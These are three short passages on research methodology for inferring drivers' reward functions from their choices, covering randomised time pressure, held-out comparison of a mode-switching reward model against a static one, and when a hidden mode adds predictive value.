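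For the driver near the exit, clips that show the hard braking can also help test whether hurry switches the driver's reward or only reduces their foresight. If the driver sees the braking and still prefers to overtake when hurried but not when calm, a switched reward becomes more likely. The researcher should assign time pressure at random, since people who choose to hurry may differ in other ways, and give everyone the same time to watch the clips.

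The last check is to compare how well the switching model and a static reward function predict held-out answers. The static function should include features of the situation and the previous clip, since beating one without them would only show that context matters. The held-out answers should come from new queries and new context clips, because a flexible model can overfit people's responses to the old ones.

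If visible events completely determine the mode, a switching model is equivalent to a single reward function that depends on those events. Choice data cannot distinguish the two, and a planner could use either. A hidden mode is useful when it persists across situations, because a user's answer to one question then helps predict their answer to an otherwise unrelated question.
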